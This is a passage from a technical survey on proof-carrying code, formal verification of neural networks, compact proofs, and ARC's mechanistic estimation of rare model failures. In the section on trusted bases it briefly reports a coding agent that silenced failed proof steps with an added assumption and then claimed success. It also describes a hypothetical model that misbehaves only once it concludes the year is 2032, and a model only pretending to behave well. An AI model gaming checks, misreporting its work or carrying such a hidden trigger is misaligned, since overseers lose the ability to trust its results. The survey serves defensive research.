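5. If it does, the consumer can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. Users may read both but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. A user writes a program that adds one to the data when this is allowed. The precondition is that the tag's address, *r*, is a valid 64-bit number, that both words are readable, and that the data word is writable if the tag is not zero.

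The generator works backwards through the program. Each read adds the condition that the address is readable, each write adds the condition that it is writable, and each branch adds a condition for both outcomes. This program happens to compute the tag's address as *r* + 8 − 8, so the formula is that, whenever the precondition holds,

readable(*r* + 8), and readable(*r* + 8 − 8), and if the tag at *r* + 8 − 8 is not zero, writable(*r* + 8).

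The proof must show that *r* + 8 − 8 equals *r*. Because the computer's arithmetic wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>, the rules allow this step only if *r* is a valid 64-bit number, which the precondition guarantees. The checker, whose code filled about five pages, accepted the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

### Why tampering does no harm

The consumer computes the formula from the program it is about to run, so it doesn't need to trust the producer. Tampering with the program almost always changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. Altering the proof makes it invalid or turns it into a proof of something else. If somebody changes both and the check still succeeds, the new program is safe too. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it shows only who supplied a program, and a trusted person can sign an unsafe one.

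"Safe" here means only that the program obeys the policy. An attacker could replace the program that adds one with a program that subtracts one, attach a valid proof, and pass the check. The consumer must also trust the generator, the proof rules and the checker, which are part of the trusted base. A mistake in any of them could let an unsafe program through.

### The packet-filter experiments

A packet filter is a short program that the kernel runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether to deliver it to an application. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, which guarantees that the filter stops.

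| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and a simple theorem prover found them in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. The usual method at the time, an interpreter that checked every memory access while the filter ran, made filters about ten times slower. The last filter in the table had to process 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the researchers' network, to save as much time over the interpreter as checking its proof had taken.

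None of these filters contains a loop. For a program with loops, the producer must also supply loop invariants, which are statements that hold at the start of every pass through a loop. Necula's example is a program that adds up the numbers in a list, with the invariant that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The proof must show that the invariant holds when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies what the policy requires. The consumer need not trust the invariants, because the producer cannot prove a false one. But invariants are hard to find. Necula and Lee had to write them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, and considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

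### From programs to trained models

Each part of the scheme has a counterpart for a trained model. The last column uses the toy network that finds the largest of four numbers.

| Proof-carrying code | Trained model | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Architecture and weights | One attention head, 8,320 weights |
| Precondition | Permitted inputs | Four whole numbers from 0 to 63 |
| Safety requirement | Specification | The answer is right on at least a stated share of inputs |
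| Formula generator | Rules that turn the weights and specification into a formula | The network's arithmetic, written out |
| Loop invariants | Explanation of the mechanism | Bounds on how strongly the head favours and copies larger numbers |
| Proof and checker | Proof and checker | Proof and checker |

The explanation is the part that most closely matches proof-carrying code. Unlike a premise in a formal safety argument, it must be proved from the weights, so an author who overstated how well the head copies small numbers could not complete the proof. The consumer can therefore accept an explanation from a source it does not trust, including an AI.

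An explanation could also shorten the proof. Necula and Lee warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of a program, especially one with many conditionals and no loops. They suggested adding invariants even where there are no loops, to break the proof into smaller pieces. Many neural networks have no loops but many conditionals, because a common kind of neuron, the ReLU, passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer of 100 ReLUs can have up to 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) combinations of active and inactive neurons. An explanation that bounds the layer's total effect on the answer could replace all these cases with one inequality. Gross and colleagues built their proofs about the toy network from such explanations.

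The comparison fails in other ways. Someone who writes a packet filter knows why it is safe, but nobody wrote a model's weights, so researchers have to discover the invariants. Memory safety is easy to define and applies to nearly every program, while researchers who debate "guaranteed safe AI" disagree about whether anyone can specify the properties that matter for a general-purpose model. The consumer cannot compute the formula without the program, but AI companies often keep their weights secret, so some researchers propose zero-knowledge certificates.

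Arithmetic is harder too. Necula and Lee's integers wrap around in a fixed, simple way. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores. A proof about the deployed model must either fix the order or leave a margin for rounding.

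*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to prove that GPU kernels, the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on a graphics chip, match a reference version. The proofs treat numbers as exact, so ordinary tests have to cover rounding and other floating-point behaviour. The agents verified nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source software and found a new bug in the tenth, in which threads could use the same memory in an unpredictable order. A proof about a model's weights needs such results because it assumes that the matrix-multiplication code is correct. But people still have to trust LARK's model of the chip, its formal version of the reference, and the software that places the data in memory.

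### Existing tools for neural networks

Neural network verifiers already check whether any input in a given region can produce a given kind of output. Many of them accept these queries in VNN-LIB, a format based on the input language of logic solvers. The network usually comes in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained models.

Suppose a tiny network computes *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and the claim is that *y* stays below 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample:

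```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

If the verifier finds values that satisfy every line, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the verifier reports that no such values exist, the claim is true, provided the verifier has no bugs.

Marabou, a neural network verifier, can attach a proof to the second kind of answer. It splits the problem according to which ReLUs are active, until each case contains only linear equations and inequalities. In the example, if *x* is at least zero, then *y* = *x*. The file requires *y* ≥ 1.5 and *x* ≤ 1, which would mean 1.5 ≤ 1, a contradiction. If *x* is negative, then *y* = −*x*, and the bound *x* ≥ −1 leads to the same contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by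 suitable numbers and adding them up gives a contradiction. Marabou stores these multipliers for each case, so the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

The first checker for these proofs was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so users had to trust its code and its rounding. Researchers later wrote another in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, which let them use exact arithmetic and prove the checker correct. Users then no longer have to trust the verifier's search, but they still have to trust that the file states the right question and that the result holds under the arithmetic of the chip that runs the network, which is not exact.

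A verifier can easily be given the wrong property to check. Engineers state properties in units such as metres or degrees, while a network may expect inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, and a mistake in the conversion yields a correct proof of the wrong property. Vehicle, a specification language, lets an author state a property once in the problem's own units. Its compiler produces queries for a verifier, a training objective that pushes the network towards the property, and a statement that a proof assistant can use in a proof about a larger system. In one demonstration, a network steers a car in a crosswind. A verifier establishes a bound on the network's output, and a proof assistant uses that bound to show that the car stays on the road. Users have to trust Vehicle's compiler, and also the verifier if it supplies no proof.

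These tools mainly check behavioural claims. An author could use them for a claim about a model's internals by cutting the network at some layer and treating the activations there as outputs. That would prove bounds on the activations, but not that they represent what the author thinks they do.

### The falling cost of proof

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. The AI has the same role as the untrusted code producer in Necula's proof-carrying code.

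Much of this has since happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to try to make it fail. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, as Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

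*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the library behind the messaging app Signal. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines. A proof about a model can therefore be far longer than any person could write. But no AI can write out 10<sup>30</sup> cases, so large networks would still need explanations that make the proof shorter.

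AI agents can also build the checkers. In Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of checkers that test the answers of logic solvers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages. The work also uncovered errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which many verification tools rely on.

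### What people still have to trust

A small checker can still wrongly reject safe programs. This happens in a modern descendant of the packet-filter experiments, the Linux kernel's system for running small user-supplied programs called eBPF programs. For example, a program might write *n* bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − *n* bytes after them. The kernel's built-in analyser tracks the second write's starting point and length separately, as numbers between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600. An extension called BCF lets the user supply a proof, here of 33 steps, that the two numbers never add up to more than 800.

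*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) identified 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which has about five thousand lines of C. The checker accepted some proof steps without examining them, so an attacker could forge a proof for an unsafe program. Cai and colleagues replaced it with a checker, also called Keel, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. Keel rejects the forged proofs and runs 1.3 times faster.

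Proving the checker correct makes the trusted base smaller, but something always remains in it.

| Project | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|
| Keel | The kernel analyser that states what to prove; the formal models of bit arithmetic, C and kernel functions; the tool that prints the C code; the compiler |
| Philipp's checkers | The core of the proof assistant Isabelle; the front end of the verifier Verus; compilers; code that reads files and prints verdicts; the human review of specifications; the tools that stop agents from changing them |
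| Anthropic and Theorem's proofs | The model of the processor and of Linux; the proof checker; the fuzz tests as a definition of correct behaviour |
| AlphaProof Code | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model; Lean's own checker |

Errors do occur in these parts. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that supports a verified compression program. The program itself had no memory errors in 105 million test runs, according to figures quoted on jmason.ie (2026). Philipp found that a version of one checker with two exit commands swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover that step. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake in the trusted base weakened a theorem,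 and Claude proved the stronger version that the paper had claimed.

An AI under pressure to produce a proof may also try to bypass the checker. Philipp cites a report of a coding agent that silenced failed proof steps by adding an assumption, then reported success. Philipp's system therefore blocks agents from editing approved specifications and attaches a manifest to each result, listing every assumption and every unverified tool. Deliberate attacks on the system never got past the verified checkers, but they exposed six gaps in the tools that enforce the rules, which Philipp then fixed. A claim record for a model could include such a manifest next to its `proof` field, so that readers can see what the proof depends on.

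Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. The software projects had an advantage because a fuzz test already includes the rule that the program must not crash on any input. AI developers' behavioural tests of language models mostly check answers to particular prompts, so Claude could not turn them into a theorem about all prompts in the same way.

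## Proofs and estimates of accuracy built from an explanation

Networks that find the largest of four numbers are a good test of whether explaining a network's internals helps to prove something about it, because the correct answer is never in dispute. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. They trained each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5 per cent of those possible, and on average the networks answer 99.92 per cent of all inputs correctly. The researchers then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy with 102 proof strategies, most of which use the explanation to shorten the work. They call the results compact proofs.

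### A general argument and a calculation

Every theorem has the same form:

average score over all inputs ≥ *b*.

Here the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the network's accuracy. An author could use any other exactly defined score.

The proof has two parts. *C* is a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number. *Q* is a mathematical argument that, for every set of weights the architecture allows,

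*C*(weights) ≤ true accuracy.

*Q* only has to be proved once. Running *C* on a particular network's weights then gives *b*, and a step-by-step record of that run completes the proof. The record is far longer than *Q*, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in *C*.

A program that always returns zero satisfies *Q* for every network, but its bound is vacuous. A program that tries every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the longest. An explanation is useful between these extremes, because an author who knows how the network works can simplify the calculation without loosening the bound too much.

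*C* must also account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. A proof cannot replace them with averages or values from other inputs, as ablation experiments do, because the real values might be less favorable to the correct answer. *C* therefore uses the least favorable values possible for the unexplained parts. If the network's answer is still right, it is right for any values those parts could take. But if the network gets an input right only because of an unexplained part, *C* has to count that input as an error.

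Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a way to grade explanations from any source, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. A false explanation cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy, whereas causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a perfect score.

### Three proofs about the same networks

The brute-force proof uses no explanation. Running a network on all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs takes about 2<sup>47</sup> operations, or 140 trillion.

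The cubic proof starts from the structure of the network. A program can multiply the weight matrices into five tables, which together determine every answer:

- how much attention the last number pays to each number;
- how much attention it pays to each position;
- how much attention to each number raises each answer's score;
- how much attention to each position raises each answer's score;
- how much the last number raises each answer's score directly, without passing through the head.

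The position tables hardly affect accuracy. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of attention to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

The proof then uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Take the input 5, 12, 9, 7, and compare it with 5, 12, 5, 7 and 9, 12, 9, 7. For any wrong answer, the head gives it a lead over 12 on the original input that lies between the leads on the other two. So if 12 wins on both of those, it also wins on the original. (*C* allows separately for the worst that position could do.)

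*C* therefore only has to examine inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves about 179,000 cases, most of which share their arithmetic. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 7, and the other two are both below 40. If the check succeeds for every value from 0 to 36 when those two are equal, then those 37 checks certify all 37 × 37 ways of mixing such values in three possible arrangements, a total of 4,107 inputs.

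For the sub-cubic proofs, *C* cannot go through every combination of three numbers, so it has to bound some effects separately even though they vary together. For example, it uses the most harmful direct effect of any last number in place of the actual last number's effect. It also treats all numbers well below the largest alike, and counts the model as wrong on any input where another number is too close to the largest. These shortcuts work only because the explanation is roughly true, in that attention depends mainly on how large a number is and the direct effect is small.

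| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks | Operations | Growth in work if the range of numbers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 (exact) | 2<sup>47</sup> | About 32 times |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2<sup>25</sup> | About 8 times |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2<sup>21</sup> | About 4 times |

The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 16, and the accuracy it proves is a further 25 points lower.

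The bound falls so fast partly because some inputs contain numbers close to the largest. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. When the input is 5, 12, 9, 7, the 12 therefore gets about 97 per cent of the attention, but when it is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only about 53 per cent. Attention to a number raises its own score about 22 points above the average rival. If that figure also holds for 39 against 40, the right answer leads by roughly 1.5 points. The direct effects are typically about 2.5 points, which is more than this lead. The network may still answer 40, because the direct effect may raise both scores by similar amounts, but a proof that assumes the worst cannot rely on that. In 28 per cent of all inputs, at least one number is between one and five below the largest.

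Authors can recover some of the loss by regrouping effects before taking worst cases. Suppose one effect is +10 and another is −10 when the largest number is even, and both are 0 when it is odd. They always cancel, but taking the worst case of each separately gives 0 and −10, a total of −10. If the author first moves the second effect's average for each largest number into the other effect, the worst case is 0, which is correct. Without this step, the average sub-cubic bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349.

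Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with a single pattern that depends only on the size of a number. Across the 151 networks, the bounds tend to be tighter where this pattern fits better. This relationship holds only among proofs of the same kind. Across all 102 strategies, proofs that use more of the explanation have looser bounds, because they use it to reduce the computation, and every simplification loses some detail.

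The reduction in computation grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2<sup>148</sup> operations. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average.

A tester who wants only a good estimate has little use for the proof, because ten thousand random inputs would measure the accuracy of a typical four-number network to within about 0.03 percentage points. The proof gives a guaranteed bound, and because it certifies inputs in groups, an author can recompute that bound for a different mix of inputs, including one that an adversary has chosen.

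### Which parts a program can check

These proofs are computer-assisted, but no proof assistant checks them. Gross and colleagues present *Q* as theorems with proofs for people to read, and they run *C* with ordinary numerical code. Their paper does not include the records of those runs. They leave the choice of proof system open, but say that the logic behind Isabelle should suffice.

The theorems also assume exact real arithmetic, while both *C* and the network use floating-point arithmetic. To account for rounding, an author has to subtract two margins from *b*, one for *C* and one for the network. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could provide these margins, but leave this to future work.

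Someone who wants a program to check the whole guarantee therefore needs *Q* written in a proof assistant's language, a checked run of *C*, and the two margins. Producing these seems well within the ability of the AI agents that have written millions of lines of proof about software. This would shrink the trusted base but would not raise a weak bound.

### How small errors make a bound vacuous

Gross and colleagues consider compounding errors the main obstacle to compact proofs. They encountered the problem inside a single attention head, whose attention table is a product of several weight matrices. One simple pattern approximates the table very well. A proof that approximates each matrix separately, without multiplying them together, takes less compute. The error in each approximation is small, but the worst-case bound on the error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the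 real error, so the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

A worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose 100 unexplained effects each add or subtract one point. If their signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 10 points in either direction, but the worst case is 100. Depth can loosen the bound further. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten.

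An author could prove that the errors do not line up by multiplying out the matrices, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Avoiding it requires another reason why the errors do not line up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short one that a person could understand.

### Modular addition and crosscoders

In 2024, Yip and colleagues next tried compact proofs on networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock). These networks have an MLP after the attention head, and the argument about weighted averages does not cover an MLP. To avoid checking the MLP's neurons case by case in the proof, an author must explain what the MLP computes. Another team has used compact proofs in a dispute over how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition.

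In all this work, a person had to write a new proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations at many layers from a single set of features.

The loss is at most the sum of two distances: from the network's final activations to the crosscoder's version of them, and from that version to the right answer. A program can compute the distance to the right answer directly. It bounds the other distance one layer at a time:

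error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before the layer + new error.

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. The new error is the gap between the layer's output on the rebuilt activations and the output the crosscoder predicts. To bound this gap with little compute, the program treats each feature as acting alone, so any interaction between features adds to the error.

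Features interact a lot, but for each neuron in an MLP, the method keeps only the feature that contributes most. The researchers tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the top feature supplied on average only about 30 per cent of the total contribution from all features, so most of the computation fell into the error term. Penalising the other features during training raised the share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in the error when reconstructing activations. Reaching 80 per cent increased that error by about a fifth.

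This gives non-vacuous bounds for a single MLP layer but vacuous ones for the whole model. The researchers acknowledge this and regard their measure of interaction as the main result. A claim record could still include a bound for one layer. But even with bounds for every layer, much of the work of bounding the whole model would remain, because the errors grow when the program joins the layers.

### Estimates in place of guarantees

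Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund their project, has built its programme around this idea. An algorithm of the kind ARC has in mind would treat the signs of 100 unexplained effects as unrelated and estimate their total at around 10. It would revise this estimate only if given a reason to expect the signs to match.

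A heuristic estimate, which ARC now usually calls a mechanistic estimate, is a number that an algorithm works out from the structure of a network, presuming that quantities are independent unless it has information to the contrary. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this algorithm as taking the network's weights and an explanation as inputs and returning an estimate of some quantity, such as the accuracy or the chance of a catastrophic output. The explanation only has to lead to good estimates, so it may be as large as the network and make no sense to a person.

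An algorithm of this kind may run the network on some inputs, but it is not allowed to generalise from them. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests that its average output is 0, and the algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate an average of 1. ARC's algorithm should count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep assuming an average of 0 for the inputs it hasn't tried. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, a short explanation of this exists, and the algorithm may change its estimate for the untried inputs only when it receives that explanation.

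### The matching sampling principle

The obvious rival to such an estimate is random sampling, and ARC conjectures that a good enough algorithm can always keep up with it. This is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every architecture has an estimation algorithm, and every set of weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for any tolerance *ε*:

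- the algorithm takes about as long as running the network on 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup> inputs;
- its squared error is at most *ε*<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output, which is the squared error to expect from that many random samples;
- it is mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the structure of the network.

This requirement is too easy to satisfy as it stands, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input in two. One part is a randomly drawn context, and the algorithm has to estimate the network's average output for that context. The algorithm's error must be small on average over contexts, and a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them.

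ARC argues for the conjecture on the grounds that a surprising result must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might look as if it should output 1 half the time but do so only 49 per cent of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. If only ten of the bits affect the output, the explanation can identify them, and the algorithm can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits, which takes fewer runs.

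Because an explanation is only useful if someone can find it, a more practical version of the principle adds a second algorithm that builds the explanation by following the network's training. This algorithm can take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Neither version is fully formal, since ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

### Surprise accounting and the AlgZoo networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing such estimates. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

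| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | An estimate far cheaper than sampling, and a full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | An estimate about as efficient as sampling, and probably a full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

ARC defines "full understanding" using surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had a one-in-two chance of coming out as it did adds one bit, and one that had a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's actual accuracy once the estimate is known. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

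The ten-parameter network takes two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. The network compares two output scores, whose difference has the form *a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, with different coefficients in each of six regions. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the network is accurate only because the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

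| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Near equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly about as much optimisation as training needed to make those coefficients nearly equal. Checking regions one by one would not count as understanding a deep network, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth and the checks would soon add up to more bits than the weights contain.

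The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compute similar maximums that exclude a different number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which gets 99 per cent of lists right, more than the trained one does. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the handmade version. It also did not account for the errors in its approximations. As a result, it could not estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

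The comparison with sampling shows how much the account of those five neurons leaves out, though many readers would probably accept it as an explanation of the network. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain, since the network that finds the largest of four numbers has 19 times as many and is much easier to explain.

### Beating sampling on random networks

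ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm estimates a given network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without sampling that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a whole layer, the algorithm tracks the mean and variance of each neuron and how pairs of neurons vary together. These are the lowest cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. Higher cumulants describe how the activations depart from a bell curve. The algorithm carries the cumulants through each matrix and ReLU to the output.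 Tracking more cumulants takes longer but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width of the network. The theorem covers only polynomial activation functions, but their experiments use ReLUs, which are not polynomials. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. Nobody knows whether such methods can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms.

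The general method dates from 2022. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC only found the details that made the method accurate after setting out to beat sampling. This is a reason to score explanations against a baseline, whether or not the wider programme succeeds.

Trained networks differ because training selects weights that work together in ways the algorithm would not account for. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured part and a random part, but have not yet worked out how to do this.

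### Why an estimate might reveal rare failures

Sampling works worst for very rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If an explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. ARC points out that estimating this probability by sampling would take around 10<sup>18</sup> runs, while estimating each condition separately takes about three million in total.

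Such a small probability matters because circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to fool it with fake news articles, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Testers might do better to randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the name of the president, and estimate the probability of bad behaviour over all the resulting articles. The estimation algorithm might find three neurons that would together trigger the behaviour, even if no test article had activated all three. The developer could then train the model to make that combination less likely. ARC hopes to do this without a single example of a catastrophic output.

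The evidence so far comes from small networks. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron in random networks crosses a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of roughly 1 in 570,000, where sampling is less accurate than guessing zero, their typical error was under 30 per cent. Their method outperformed every other method they tried until the probability fell to about 1 in 50 million.

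Results on trained language models are less encouraging. Hilton and a colleague tested models with one to four layers on outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method based on the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which deliberately picks inputs likely to cause the output and then corrects for that choice. Hilton expects methods like importance sampling to fail when a trigger is very hard to find, as in the 2032 example, but the experiments did not include such triggers.

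### What an estimate gives up

A proved bound is never higher than the true accuracy, but an estimate can err in either direction. The theorem for random MLPs limits the error only on average over many networks, and the matching sampling principle, even if true, would limit it only on average over contexts. The error could therefore still be large for the particular model a developer wants to release or the particular kind of failure a regulator cares about. If developers train a model to lower an estimate, the model might also learn to exploit the estimate's errors.

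An estimate also requires more trust in whoever supplies the explanation than a proof does. In proof-carrying code, nobody can prove a false invariant, and in a compact proof, a false explanation only weakens the bound. ARC does not require its algorithm to verify the explanation. One reason is that training might select a network that is unusual by chance, and a short explanation could include this fact but not demonstrate it. ARC says that requiring verification would mean multiplying the algorithm's allowed time by the number of parameters, which it does not expect to be feasible.

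This may be acceptable for a developer that runs the explaining algorithm during its own training. It is a serious weakness for outsiders, because a developer could supply an explanation that leaves out a dangerous mechanism. An auditor could check the estimates against samples for common events, but not for the rare events where the estimates would be most useful. In a claim record, an estimate would therefore reach only the level of reproduction.

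### Objections to the programme and ARC's replies

A former ARC researcher has published several objections, the hardest of which concerns facts about the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because it learned this from its training data, and nothing in its structure explains why the two words go together. An explanation must therefore take some facts as given. But if it can take as given that the model behaves well when asked, it can never be used to expose a model that is only pretending to behave well. Nobody has drawn a clear line between facts that an explanation may assume and facts that it may not.

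The objector also doubts that an algorithm with limited compute would explain the right things. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any connection between the two facts. An algorithm that looks for deep explanations could use up its compute working out that gravity explains both, and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

ARC replied in 2026 that its plan had changed. It now expects to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, such as how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and the explanation should use the simplest such facts that suffice. For example, it could take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that a particular model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.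 ARC also says it no longer has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. It wants one explanation, roughly as large as the model, that helps the algorithm answer typical questions about the model and leaves unimportant details to the algorithm's own calculations.

These replies make the programme easier to test but also more ambitious, because ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained computation as a brute fact. The largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its executive director estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within a year.

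## Certificates for circuits and features on a bounded set of inputs

Worst-case errors are much smaller when the inputs can vary only a little. Some researchers therefore prove claims about a circuit, a feature or an attention head for every input close to one or a few chosen inputs, rather than for all possible inputs.

"Close" usually means inside a box, where each number in the input may move up or down by at most a radius ε. A neural network verifier can check the whole box at once, and a small box leaves fewer cases to check because few neurons switch on or off inside it. Take the tiny network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). If *x* stays between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron is always active and the second never is, so the verifier has one case to check. If *x* can range from −0.1 to 1.1, both neurons can switch at *x* = 0, so the verifier has two cases to check.

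### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea to circuits. They run a circuit by computing only its components and supplying fixed values for all other activations. A circuit is input-robust if, for every input *z* in the region,

|circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. In the experiments on this property, the other activations are all zero.

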